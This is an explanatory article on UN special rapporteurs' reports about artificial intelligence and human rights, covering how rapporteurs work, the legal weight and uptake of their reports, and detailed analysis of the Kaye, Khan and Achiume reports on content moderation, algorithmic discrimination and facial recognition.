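# UN Special Rapporteurs' reports on artificial intelligence and human rights

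## What UN special rapporteurs are and how they report on AI

A United Nations special rapporteur is an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 member states, to follow one country or one theme, such as privacy. Rapporteurs belong to the special procedures, a group that also includes "independent experts" (the same job under another title) and working groups of several people. Since 2018, several rapporteurs have written reports on artificial intelligence (AI). The reports are not legally binding on governments or companies, which makes it hard to work out what the reports have achieved.

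### Appointment and working conditions

*Human Rights Council Concludes its 61st Regular Session* (2026), an article from CGLJ, a law centre at Northeastern University, describes how rapporteurs are appointed. Governments, non-governmental organisations and national human rights institutions nominate candidates. A Consultative Group appointed by the Council reviews them and recommends names, and the Council's president then appoints a rapporteur with the approval of the member states. Rapporteurs serve for six years at most, in a personal capacity and without pay. In April 2026 CGLJ counted 46 thematic mandates and 13 for single countries.

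Rapporteurs visit countries that invite them, write to governments and companies about alleged violations, and submit reports. The UN Human Rights Council's *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025) lists 181 reports for 2024: 133 to the Council, including 64 on country visits, and 48 to the General Assembly. The AI reports are thematic, which means each covers one subject across countries.

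### From a call for submissions to a resolution

Tendayi Achiume (2020) gathered evidence for *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* in a fairly typical way. She used a public call for submissions, which invited anyone with evidence to send it in. She also drew on interviews with researchers, research by a law clinic at Harvard and a centre at New York University, and expert meetings at the University of Geneva's Global Studies Institute and two centres at the University of California, Los Angeles.

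Two years earlier, David Kaye prepared his report on AI and freedom of expression with help from a smaller group. Kaye (2018), in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, mentions an expert consultation in Geneva in June 2018, supported by a European Union grant, and thanks two researchers, Carly Nyst and Amos Toh, for essential research and drafting. Rapporteurs are unpaid. They have staff support from the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, but they plainly also depend on outside organisations that can host a meeting or lend a law clinic. Four of the five university centres that Achiume credits are in the United States.

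The UN then publishes the text under a document symbol. Achiume's report is A/HRC/44/57, from the Council's 44th session, and Kaye's is A/73/348, from the General Assembly's 73rd session. Both rapporteurs missed the submission deadline because they wanted to include the latest developments, according to a footnote in each report.

The rapporteur then presents the report in a public session called the interactive dialogue, where states and organisations respond. Speaking time is short. Under the UN Human Rights Council's (2026) programme for its June 2026 session, states sign up on an online list and each speaker gets a minute and a half. Irene Khan, who followed Kaye as rapporteur on freedom of expression, had 90 minutes on 17 June for her report on governing the digital sphere in the age of AI, and another 45 the next morning. That was enough for at most 90 speakers, even if Khan herself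 had not spoken. Afterwards, according to UN News' *From ‘media deserts’ to the invisibility of women* (2026), Khan said that most governments in the room had supported her, and added: "My question to them is, what are you going to do about it now?" She had little time left as rapporteur to press the point, as the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* records an appointment to the freedom of expression mandate at the same session.

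Reports to the General Assembly go through a similar dialogue in its Third Committee in New York, which deals with human rights. As a last formal step in either place, states negotiating a resolution on a related subject may "take note" of a report in the resolution's opening paragraphs. The General Assembly decided in 2001 that this phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

People often confuse these reports with those of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. The High Commissioner, currently Volker Türk, is a salaried UN official whose office is staffed by UN employees and writes many of its studies at the Council's request. In June 2026 the office presented a study to the Council on states' obligations across the life cycle of new digital technologies (A/HRC/62/33), and the UN Human Rights Council (2026) lists Peggy Hicks, an office director, as the speaker. According to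 CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office wants states to prevent, assess and remedy AI risks through systematic human rights due diligence, above all in high-risk public and military uses. Rapporteurs recommend much the same things, but each of their reports gives the judgment of one named person, while the High Commissioner's reports give the position of a UN institution.

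### What force a report has

A rapporteur cannot create obligations, only argue about what existing ones require. Two treaties do most of the work in the AI reports.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), which the General Assembly adopted in 1966, binds the states that have ratified it. Article 17 protects privacy, article 19 protects opinion and expression, and article 26 protects equality before the law. None of these articles mentions computers, so a rapporteur has to show, for instance, why an automated filter that deletes lawful posts restricts expression under article 19.

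The 1965 International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (the Racial Discrimination Convention) covers distinctions based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin that have a discriminatory purpose or effect. The inclusion of effects is important for AI because it means a state can breach the Convention with software whose makers meant no harm.

Companies are not parties to either treaty, so for them the rapporteurs turn to the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in 2011. Under these, companies should avoid harming human rights, check their operations for such harm and help to remedy it. The Principles are not binding, which is why UN documents refer to the "obligations" of states but the "responsibilities" of businesses. National law can make these responsibilities binding. The UN Human Rights Council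 (2025) published a study by the UN's working group on business and human rights on how states and firms buy and deploy AI. The working group observed that states were moving from voluntary guidelines to binding legislation, according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*.

A report's legal weight depends on how persuasively it interprets the treaties. Judges, legislators and the committees that supervise the treaties may adopt its interpretation, but a government may respond that it is one expert's opinion. Kaye wrote that his report "does not pretend to be the last word" on AI and human rights.

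### Three levels of uptake

A report's uptake, meaning what others do in response to it, can happen at three levels. At the lowest, somebody cites the report in a resolution, a judgment or a company policy. At the next, a legislature, regulator or company adopts what the rapporteur called for as a rule or policy. At the highest, practice changes. For example, a police force stops using a system, or someone refused a benefit by a machine gets an explanation. A report can be cited hundreds of times without changing any rules, and a rule that is adopted can go unenforced.

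Adoption is also easy to misread, because a law that matches a recommendation may have other causes. In 2020 Achiume told the Council that the discriminatory effect of some technologies would require banning them outright. Four years later the European Union adopted its AI Act, which forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. But the idea of banning facial recognition predated her report and had other powerful backers afterwards. San Francisco barred its own departments from using the technology in May 2019, and Achiume herself cited "recent moves to ban facial recognition technologies" in some parts of the world to support her demand, according to UN News' *Independent rights expert says emerging technologies entrenching racism, discrimination*. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities also called for a ban. Crediting Achiume would require more specific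 evidence, such as a drafting record that names her report or a provision that nobody else had proposed.

Figures on how states respond exist mainly for letters. According to the UN Human Rights Council, rapporteurs and working groups sent 665 letters to 124 states and 145 non-state actors in 2024. The secretariat counted 308 substantive replies and put the reply rate at 46.62 per cent. Since 2019, only substantive replies have counted towards the rate. The rate is still a poor measure of compliance, because it combines governments with companies and a reply that denies everything may count as substantive. It also does not directly measure responses to the AI reports, since recommendations in thematic reports do not call for a reply.

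Country visits are a second, rougher measure of states' cooperation. By the end of 2024, 128 states had issued standing invitations to all thematic rapporteurs, but 19 states had never received a visit, and 16 of those had received requests but not accepted them. OHCHR, the High Commissioner's office, has counted 91 countries without a visit in the previous five years, and 24 that had accepted no visits in that time despite having five or more requests pending.

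### Budget cuts and the United States

The system is now shrinking. In June 2025, Türk (2025) circulated a list of Council-mandated activities that his office could not deliver in 2025 or 2026, starting with a commission of inquiry on the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The cuts deepened in 2026. In a joint statement to the Council, the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR, 2026), a Geneva organisation that campaigns for the special procedures, reported that country visits had fallen by half and working group sessions by a third or more. It also reported cuts to staff and consultations, and much of the evidence in AI reports comes from consultations.

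Reporting to the General Assembly in New York is shrinking too. The Assembly wants a lighter workload for its Third Committee, and states have discussed a roadmap under which three to five fewer mandates would report each year. ISHR's *General Assembly reporting cuts to Special Procedures mandates* (2026) puts the total reduction at roughly 9 to 15 reports over the 2026 to 2028 sessions, and notes that the Assembly never formally adopted the roadmap. Funding from the UN's regular budget falls with the number of reports. In ISHR's *Letter to UN Member States on Special Procedures reporting* (2026), eleven organisations, including Amnesty International and Privacy International, objected that the proposals then before the Council would fall overwhelmingly on civil and political rights mandates, which include freedom of expression and privacy. According to the letter, rapporteurs presented 36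 reports to the Assembly in 2014 and 49 in 2025, an increase that prompted the complaint about workload.

Much of the shortage comes from unpaid US contributions. As of 30 March 2026 the United States owed 2.19 billion dollars to the UN's regular budget, more than 95 per cent of the shortfall, according to a statement collected in *Posts Tagged ‘UN Special Rapporteurs’* on a human rights blog. President Donald Trump ordered an end to US participation in the Council in February 2025. Later that year the US government imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese, the rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territory. Albanese holds a country mandate and the dispute was not about AI, but most of the largest AI companies are American, so the sanctions are a precedent for any rapporteur who plans to criticise those companies by name.

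The Third Committee met from 1 October to 20 November 2026. According to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026), it was expected to hold dialogues with 88 human rights experts, UN officials and entities.

### The AI reports since 2018

The table below lists the main reports. Besides those of Kaye, Achiume and Khan, it includes Philip Alston's 2019 report on digital welfare states, the reports of the privacy rapporteurs Joseph Cannataci and Ana Brian Nougrères, and a 2024 report by Ashwini K.P., Achiume's successor. The entry for Farida Shaheed's report on education is based on UN Press' *‘Promise of Artificial Intelligence Must Not Blind Us to Risks’*, an account of her dialogue with the Third Committee. *Independence of judges and lawyers* (Satterthwaite, 2025) covers AI in the courts.

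Two reports cover less familiar topics. In *Artificial intelligence and international solidarity* (2024), Cecilia Bailliet, the independent expert on international solidarity, argued that AI should incorporate solidarity between peoples from the design stage. Xanthaki (2025), the rapporteur on cultural rights, examined how AI restricts human creativity and objected that enthusiasm for the technology was crowding out urgently needed safeguards.

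| Year | Mandate | Symbol | Subject | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Freedom of expression (Kaye) | A/73/348 | AI and the information environment | Human rights impact assessments and independent audits |
| 2019 | Extreme poverty (Alston) | A/74/493 | Digital welfare states | Use technology to raise living standards, not to cut and police benefits |
| 2020 | Racism (Achiume) | A/HRC/44/57 | Racial discrimination and digital technology | Equality-based regulation, remedies, and bans where necessary |
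| 2021 | Privacy (Cannataci) | A/HRC/46/37 | AI and privacy; children's privacy | Privacy safeguards from the planning stage |
| 2023 | Privacy (Brian Nougrères) | A/78/310 | Personal data in AI | Transparency and explainability |
| 2024 | Racism (Ashwini) | A/HRC/56/68 | AI and racial discrimination | Binding human rights due diligence |
| 2024 | International solidarity (Bailliet) | A/79/170 | AI and solidarity | Human-centred AI with solidarity "by design" |
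| 2024 | Education (Shaheed) | A/79/520 | AI in education | Robust legal and ethical frameworks |
| 2025 | Working group on business (UN Human Rights Council) | A/HRC/59/53 | Buying and deploying AI | Alignment with the UN Guiding Principles |
| 2025 | Judges and lawyers (Satterthwaite) | A/80/169 | AI in judicial systems | Judges keep control of how courts use AI |
| 2025 | Cultural rights (Xanthaki) | A/80/278 | AI and creativity | Cultural rights at the centre of AI policy |
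| 2026 | Freedom of expression (Khan) | A/HRC/62/67 | Governing the digital sphere | States must act on their own human rights duties |

Seven of these twelve reports went to the General Assembly, the channel that states are now narrowing.

Other mandates have also reported on AI. The working group on discrimination against women and girls brought a report on AI and related technologies (A/HRC/62/48) to the June 2026 session, according to the programme of the UN Human Rights Council (2026). The secretariat also lists 2024 reports on AI and new technologies by the working group on people of African descent (A/HRC/57/70) and the rapporteur on the sale and sexual exploitation of children (A/79/122).

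## David Kaye's 2018 report on AI and freedom of expression

David Kaye, an American law professor, held the freedom of expression mandate from 2014 to 2020 and published his AI report in August 2018. It covers the "information environment", meaning search engines, newsfeeds and messaging services, together with the companies and governments that shape them. Kaye's main worry is secrecy. Software determines what people see and which of their posts stay up, and most people cannot find out that this has happened, let alone contest the outcome.

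### Three features and three uses

Kaye identifies automation, data analysis and adaptability as the features of AI that need scrutiny. Automation removes people from part of a decision. This can reduce bias, since a border system that flags travellers by visa status leaves officers less room to judge by appearance. But the visa records may themselves be biased, and officials who trust the system stop checking it. Data analysis finds correlations in huge datasets, but these may not reflect causes. It can also trace supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. Adaptability lets a system produce results its makers did not foresee, so they struggle to predict harm or explain it afterwards.

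He then looks at how companies use AI online. They rank and personalise what each user sees, which can bring people timelier information in more languages. But ranking by engagement buries posts that get few reactions and promotes inflammatory ones. Companies moderate content by matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known terrorist or child abuse images, filtering keywords, and classifying text and pictures. They also build user profiles for advertisers, some of whom have used these profiles to hide job and housing advertisements from older workers, women or ethnic minorities.

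The report's most detailed criticism is of content moderation, and much of it concerns incentives. Wrongly deleting a lawful post has few consequences for a company, so a filter that cannot judge context will tend to delete too much. Instagram's DeepText tool treated "Mexican" as a slur because its training data linked the word with "illegal". Human reviewers are a weaker safeguard than they seem, since they tend to defer to the machine. Governments add to the pressure to delete content. In March 2018, for example, the European Commission recommended automatic filters against terrorist content.

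Kaye meant the report to be read alongside A/HRC/38/35, his report to the Human Rights Council on content moderation from earlier that year. According to a summary by the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of digital rights groups, the earlier report's central idea is that companies have created a "platform law" without much clarity, consistency or accountability. Kaye wanted them to base their rules on human rights law instead.

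### Why opinion and expression are separate rights

Article 19(1) of the Covenant protects the right to hold opinions and allows no exceptions. Article 19(2) protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek and receive information. Article 19(3) lets states restrict expression if the restriction meets three conditions. It must be set out in a clear and public law (legality). It must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals (legitimate aim). And it must be the least intrusive measure that works (necessity and proportionality).

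Because of this separation, a government can argue that an order to filter posts is necessary, and a court can weigh that argument, but no reason can justify interfering with how people form opinions. To determine what counts as interference, Kaye relies on the Human Rights Committee, which supervises the Covenant and requires that people be free from undue coercion in developing their beliefs. Re-education camps clearly violate that requirement. In a 2003 case about a South Korean prisoner whom the authorities had pressed to renounce his political beliefs, the Committee found that even offers of preferential treatment could violate it.

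Kaye leaves open whether a newsfeed can interfere with the right to form an opinion. Newspaper editors have always chosen what goes on the front page, and advertisers have always tried to create desires. But a handful of companies handle nearly all online searches, and their users may take the rankings to be objective. With hardly any case law on the issue, Kaye finds "more questions than answers" and asks companies, at the very least, to explain how they select and personalise content.

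Later in the report, Kaye takes a firmer position, saying that AI must not "invisibly supplant, manipulate or interfere with" people's ability to form opinions. He sets no threshold for what counts as interference, however. Read literally, the rule could cover any ranking that users do not know about, which would be a very broad ban because the right to hold opinions is absolute. Companies are not parties to the Covenant, so anyone complaining under it about a commercial newsfeed would have to argue that the state failed to protect people from it.

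### The recommendations, and one deleted post

Kaye says states should consult the public and assess the human rights impact before they buy or use an AI system, and have outside experts audit it regularly. They should look especially at its effects on minorities, political opponents and activists. He also recommends schemes that oblige companies to carry out impact assessments and audits. To promote competition, he calls for rules against monopolies, services that work with one another, and network neutrality.

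Kaye recommends that companies ground their terms of service in human rights, disclose where they use automation, and check both input data and results for discrimination. He says they should consult affected groups before launching a system or introducing an existing one in a new country. They should also make all AI code auditable, publish the results of assessments and audits, and let users complain to a human being.

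In October 2020, for example, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image for a breast cancer campaign, with eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity deleted it. The Oversight Board, a review body that Facebook set up, said in its decision *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* that the software had failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "Breast Cancer". Facebook's rules expressly allowed such pictures, but the user received a notice about Instagram's guidelines, which did not mention that exception. The post came back in December, after the campaign was over.

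Under Kaye's recommendations, the company would have assessed and consulted on the filter before using it in Brazil, which might have exposed its trouble with Portuguese. The notice would have told the user that software made the decision, and roughly on what grounds, even if a moderator had approved the software's suggestion. A person would have reviewed the appeal promptly. Afterwards, the company would have published how many posts its software removed, how often moderators approved the software's suggestions, how often users contested removals and how often they won.

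These figures are useful, but the filter's error rate cannot be calculated from them. Suppose the filter removes a million posts, users contest 50,000 of the removals, and moderators restore 20,000 posts. Two in five of the contested removals were wrong, but the share of all removals that were wrong could be anything from 2 per cent upwards, because many people never appeal. Measuring it would require checking a random sample of all removals.

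### Ethics codes and trade secrets

Companies and governments were already issuing many AI ethics codes by 2018. Kaye suspected that enthusiasm for ethics often concealed resistance to regulation. He also complained that a British parliamentary committee had written 200 pages on AI without mentioning human rights. His main argument is that human rights law, unlike ethics, binds every state. Ethics codes may help apply the law to particular cases but cannot replace it.

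This argument is convincing for governments but weaker for companies, because Kaye's demands on companies rest on the UN Guiding Principles, which are not binding either. For a company's users, the advantage of human rights law over an ethics code is mostly its content. It provides rules that the company did not write, an established test for restrictions, and a right to a remedy, all of which a company can leave out of its own ethics code.

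A practical objection to audits is that outsiders would learn trade secrets. Kaye concedes that this worry may be well founded, but argues that a public agency has to account for its decisions, so a supplier that sells it a system cannot refuse to explain how the system works. For other cases, he lists ways to audit in confidence. A company could deposit its algorithm with a trusted expert. A regulator could inspect it privately, as regulators in Australia and New Zealand do with gambling machines. Or the company could use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique for showing that a program has some property without revealing the program.

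The first two are more promising for moderation. A zero-knowledge proof works only for a property that someone can define exactly, and nobody can define "understands irony" that way. Inspection also has a weakness. Companies update their systems constantly, as Kaye notes elsewhere, so an audit of last year's filter may not describe this year's. This is presumably why he wants audits to be ongoing.

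### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022 and fully applicable since February 2024, turns much of this into law. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| What Kaye asked for | What the Act requires | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that software took the decision | A statement of reasons that mentions any use of automation | Little difference |
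| Human review of complaints | A free appeal, which qualified staff supervise and software alone may not decide | Staff need only supervise |
| Figures on removals, challenges and reversals | Public reports, including error rates for automated tools | Platforms calculate the error rates themselves |
| Published impact assessments before deployment | Risk assessments every year and before critical new functions | Only the largest services; they may withhold confidential parts |
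| Independent audits with published results | An independent audit every year, at the company's expense | Only the largest services; they may withhold confidential parts |

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database, which has received billions of them. The database lets researchers examine individual decisions, whereas Kaye had asked only for totals. The Act requires platforms to disclose their main ranking criteria, and the largest must offer at least one ranking option that does not rely on profiling. These requirements are close to the minimum Kaye set when he left the question about opinion open.

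His demands became law in Europe, but that does not show that he caused it. The Act's preamble mentions the UN Guiding Principles but no rapporteur. Some of the ideas were older than his report. In May 2018 a group of academics and campaigners published the Santa Clara Principles, which called on platforms to publish numbers, give notice and allow appeals. Kaye credits the research institute AI Now with the model for his impact assessments.

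Practice does not always match the table. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence when they appealed. Such an appeal would hardly have helped the Brazilian user, who needed to explain the picture's purpose.

### The Oversight Board and Meta

The report's influence is clearest in the Brazilian case. Facebook (now Meta) had restored the post and asked the Oversight Board to drop the case. It also argued that the Board should consider the outcome, not whether a machine or a person had produced it. The Board disagreed on both points in January 2021. It cited A/73/348 twice, on the inability of automated tools to understand context and on the need to offer human review, and drew on A/HRC/38/35 for the company's duty to provide a remedy.

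The Board's recommendations were close to Kaye's. It called for telling users when automation removes their content, letting them appeal to a human, and publishing the number of automated removals and the share reversed. Kaye wanted outside audits, but the Board asked for an internal procedure that would continuously check a representative sample of automated removals, which would catch mistakes that nobody appeals.

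Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post, but not its policy recommendations. Meta says that in February 2021 it committed to act on three of the recommendations, including better detection of such images, and was still assessing three more. It later declined to guarantee human appeals in nudity cases. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024), a decision on a similar removal, records that refusal and repeats the request. Meta had said it was already carrying out another recommendation, but published nothing to prove it. Legislation has since given users in the EU roughly the right to human appeals that Meta declined to guarantee.

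In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful speech, and focus its automated filters on illegal and severe violations. It would act on less serious violations only after a user reported them. Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes.

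Kaye's report supports part of this, since he warned that filters delete too much. But he also asked for impact assessments and public consultation before changes of this size. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for acting hastily and for publishing nothing about any prior human rights checks.

### What has dated

Kaye called artificial general intelligence "still-distant" and expected only narrow systems, each built for its own task, for the foreseeable future. Today's general-purpose models, which write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, do not fit that expectation. His statement that algorithms cannot detect irony or assess cultural context is also no longer true in general, although models still make mistakes with both. He wrote that humans always determine how AI outputs are used, but that is no longer true of AI agents that act without a person approving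 each step. The case for notice and appeal still holds, because even improved filters make mistakes that users need a way to correct.

Kaye also advised caution about comprehensive AI laws, which he thought might lack detail and so be too strict or too lax. No state had proposed such a law at the time. The EU has since passed a general AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the latter being closer to the sector-specific regulation he preferred.

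The report's biggest omission is AI that produces content. All three uses Kaye discusses involve software that sorts, removes or targets material, most of it made by people.

### Irene Khan's 2026 report

Irene Khan addresses generative AI in her final report, A/HRC/62/67, which CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* dates to 11 June 2026. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*, Khan is concerned that AI-generated search summaries keep readers away from news sites and reduce the sites' advertising income. She also warns about chatbots that form manipulative relationships with children, and about companies that both generate content and control the platforms where people see it.

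Kaye's procedures do not help much when a search summary leaves out a newspaper's story. They apply when an author's post has been removed, but in this case nobody has deleted anything, and the newspaper has no decision to appeal against.

Khan judges that the older demands have been poorly met. Media Rights Agenda reports her finding that technology companies had recently relaxed moderation and cut back independent fact-checking without adequate human rights due diligence. According to notes on the report and the dialogue by GICJ, a non-governmental organisation in Geneva, she again called for impact assessments, independent oversight and more openness about algorithms, much the same measures Kaye had sought eight years earlier.

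Khan puts far more weight than Kaye did on the power of a few companies. At a press conference (automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*), she said that breaking their monopoly must be a priority and pointed out that one company's revenue exceeds the gross domestic product of 130 countries. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the company's size, because revenue counts all sales and gross domestic product only the value added. Her other proposals include independent regulators, coalitions of smaller states and campaigners, and investment in alternatives. According to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Cinemata named in UN Special Rapporteur's final report on freedom of expression*, her examples of alternatives include the decentralised network Mastodon and Cinemata, a non-profit video platform in the Asia-Pacific region.

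Khan sees no gaps in international human rights law, only a lack of political will. This is hard to reconcile with the question Kaye left unanswered. Khan told reporters that the public no longer controls its own freedom of opinion, and Pundurs (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council 62nd Session*, said on behalf of the Nordic and Baltic states that they shared her concern about how people form opinions. If this loss of control breaches an absolute right, someone still has to define where persuasion ends and interference begins.

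Judging by GICJ's notes, the support Khan said she had from governments was qualified. The EU cited the Digital Services Act and the AI Act as evidence of what it was already doing. India called the report biased and inconsistent and defended its need for tools against cybercrime and disinformation. China rejected her statements about it, including those on Hong Kong's national security law. Russia and Türkiye agreed that states and technology companies were growing too close, and blamed other countries for it. The notes don't record any government promising to carry out a particular recommendation.

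On 6 July 2026 the Council unanimously adopted a resolution on freedom of opinion and expression. The resolution urges governments to stop imprisoning people for media offences and repeats the requirements of lawfulness, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*. Khan's successor is Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez. By November the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human rights groups, had sent him its proposals for the mandate's priorities (Anjum, 2026, *GNI Submission on the Strategic Priorities of the UN Special Rapporteur*).

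## Tendayi Achiume's 2020 report on racial discrimination and digital technology

Tendayi Achiume, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was the rapporteur on racism from 2017 to 2022. Her report on "emerging digital technologies", dated 18 June 2020, covers AI along with simpler software and databases. Achiume argues that technology reflects the society that makes it, so engineers cannot remove discrimination just by giving their systems better data.

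### Why better data is not enough

Achiume argues that discrimination in digital technology comes partly from data. Police records, for instance, show where officers looked for crime, so software that learns from them will send officers back to the same neighbourhoods. Designers also decide what a system should predict, and that choice can favour one group even when the data are accurate. These designers work mostly in a few companies and elite universities, where the staff tend to be white, affluent and male. Their employers want profit, and in a racially unequal economy a profitable product will usually leave the inequality in place.

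Achiume concludes that "the heart of the issue is a political, social and economic one". She wants experts on discrimination to work alongside engineers, and affected communities to have a say in the decisions.

Achiume cites research linking the industry's lack of diversity to biased products, but she does not show that a more diverse team would have built a particular system differently. She also repeats the AI Now Institute's claim that AI systems are "systems of discrimination" because they rank and classify. This conflates two meanings of "discrimination". A hospital that sorts patients by urgency discriminates between them, but the Racial Discrimination Convention prohibits only racial distinctions that impair people's rights.

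### Three levels of discrimination

In cases of explicit prejudice, people deliberately use technology to spread hatred. Before the 2018 US elections, bots (automated accounts) made up 28 per cent of the Twitter accounts that posted antisemitic tweets and produced 43 per cent of those tweets.

A system's design or use can discriminate directly or indirectly. Discrimination is direct if the system treats people differently because of race, and indirect if an apparently neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others, even if nobody intended it. Paraguay's digital employment service, for example, discriminated indirectly because it worked only in Spanish, which fewer than half of the country's rural indigenous people speak.

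In a discriminatory structure, several systems together exclude a group from much of ordinary life. In China, police scan the phones of Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, at checkpoints. The state collects their DNA and iris scans, and cameras pick them out by appearance and log their movements. A complaint about one checkpoint would not address most of the harm.

The boundary between the last two levels is blurry. Achiume classes London's Gangs Violence Matrix, a police database of suspected gang members, as direct or indirect discrimination. Black people made up 78 per cent of those listed, but only 27 per cent of those responsible for serious youth violence on the police's own figures. The police also shared the list with job centres, housing associations and schools, so an entry could harm someone in several parts of life, which looks more like structural discrimination. The classification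 affects the remedy, because deleting a name from the database does not delete the copies that other institutions hold.

### The health-care algorithm

Achiume's best evidence of indirect discrimination comes from American hospitals, which use commercial software to find patients with complex illnesses and offer them extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had more access than outside researchers usually get, with the product's inputs and scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

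The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance data, which included age, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital used this prediction as a measure of need. Patients in the top 3 per cent of predicted costs qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But spending was a poor measure of need, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest possible reasons, including poor access to care, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors.

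Black patients tended to get lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients just above and just below were equally sick. The share of automatic places going to Black patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Achiume misstates this result. She writes that, compared with white patients, the algorithm "failed to identify less than half the number of black patients", which would mean that it missed more white patients than Black ones.

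Doctors' judgment only slightly raised the share of Black patients in the programme, to 19.2 per cent from the 18.3 per cent expected if doctors had picked at random among people with similar scores.

Changing what the software predicted worked much better. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model on costs, and 26.7 per cent Black when they trained one on chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

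This partly supports Achiume, because the cost data were accurate and cleaning them would have achieved nothing. But it is hard to reconcile with her claim that better modelling will not cure discrimination, because a technical change removed most of the bias in the scores. The change could not remove the $1,801 gap in spending, though, which comes from how the health system treats people.

### Robo-debt did not use machine learning

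Achiume presents Australia's "robo-debt" scheme as part of a discriminatory structure in welfare, and writes that it used machine learning to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The official inquiries describe a much simpler system. Glenn (2017), writing as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, explains in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the software compared the income people had declared to the benefits agency with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If someone did not resolve a discrepancy, the software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period of employment.

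Suppose a casual worker earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then got no more shifts and claimed benefits. If the employer listed the job as lasting all year, the software would simply divide the total by 26 and assume an income of 1,000 dollars in each fortnight. It would then demand repayment of benefits for fortnights in which the worker had truthfully declared no income.

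Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher quoted in *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023), said that the later Royal Commission had clearly found no AI in the scheme. Some scholars define AI more broadly. *The Automated Welfare State*, a 2023 book chapter, treats all automated decision-making as a subset of AI, but even under that definition "machine learning" is the wrong term for the scheme.

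The mistake matters because a law about AI may not cover the next robo-debt. The EU's AI Act, for instance, excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) avoided this problem by addressing automation in general. It recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

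Achiume's figure of 20 to 40 per cent "false positives" also needs qualifying. According to Glenn, the agency raised no debt in about 20 per cent of cases after contacting the person, much as under the old manual process, and he objected to calling this an error rate. But later events undermined his conclusion that the debts were accurate on the information available. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaged income alone. A judge later put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion Australian dollars, claimed from some 433,000 people. According to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), the scheme cost the government 565 million dollars instead of saving money.

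Automation made the scheme far bigger. The agency had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand and expected to handle 783,000 in 2016–17. It saved work partly by making people find old payslips instead of having its staff ask employers for the information. Achiume concludes that Indigenous Australians were harmed most, because they receive benefits at higher rates than white Australians. That is plausible, but she gives no figures on debts by ethnicity.

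### Facial recognition then and now

Achiume quotes a 2019 review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. But some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which the institute took as an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may reduce the disparity.

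The best software has since become much more accurate, but police do not always use it. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the program that police used to search a national database of faces. At one setting, the program returned a false match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people who were not in the database. The rate was 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people, and it reached 9.9 per cent for Black women. The government said it had bought a replacement in which testers had found no statistically significant bias.

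Better data and engineering can reduce these errors, but they do not answer Achiume's broader objection, because a camera network that correctly identified every Uighur would make their persecution more effective.

### The recommendations

Achiume addresses most of her recommendations to states. She says public bodies should have to assess a system's effects on racial equality before adopting it, and representatives of marginalised groups should help design and carry out the assessment. Public bodies should use only systems that outsiders can audit. The state may have to ban a system until its risk of discrimination can be reduced enough, as San Francisco did with facial recognition. Kaye had also asked for assessments and audits, but Achiume insists that the assessments be compulsory and deal specifically with race.

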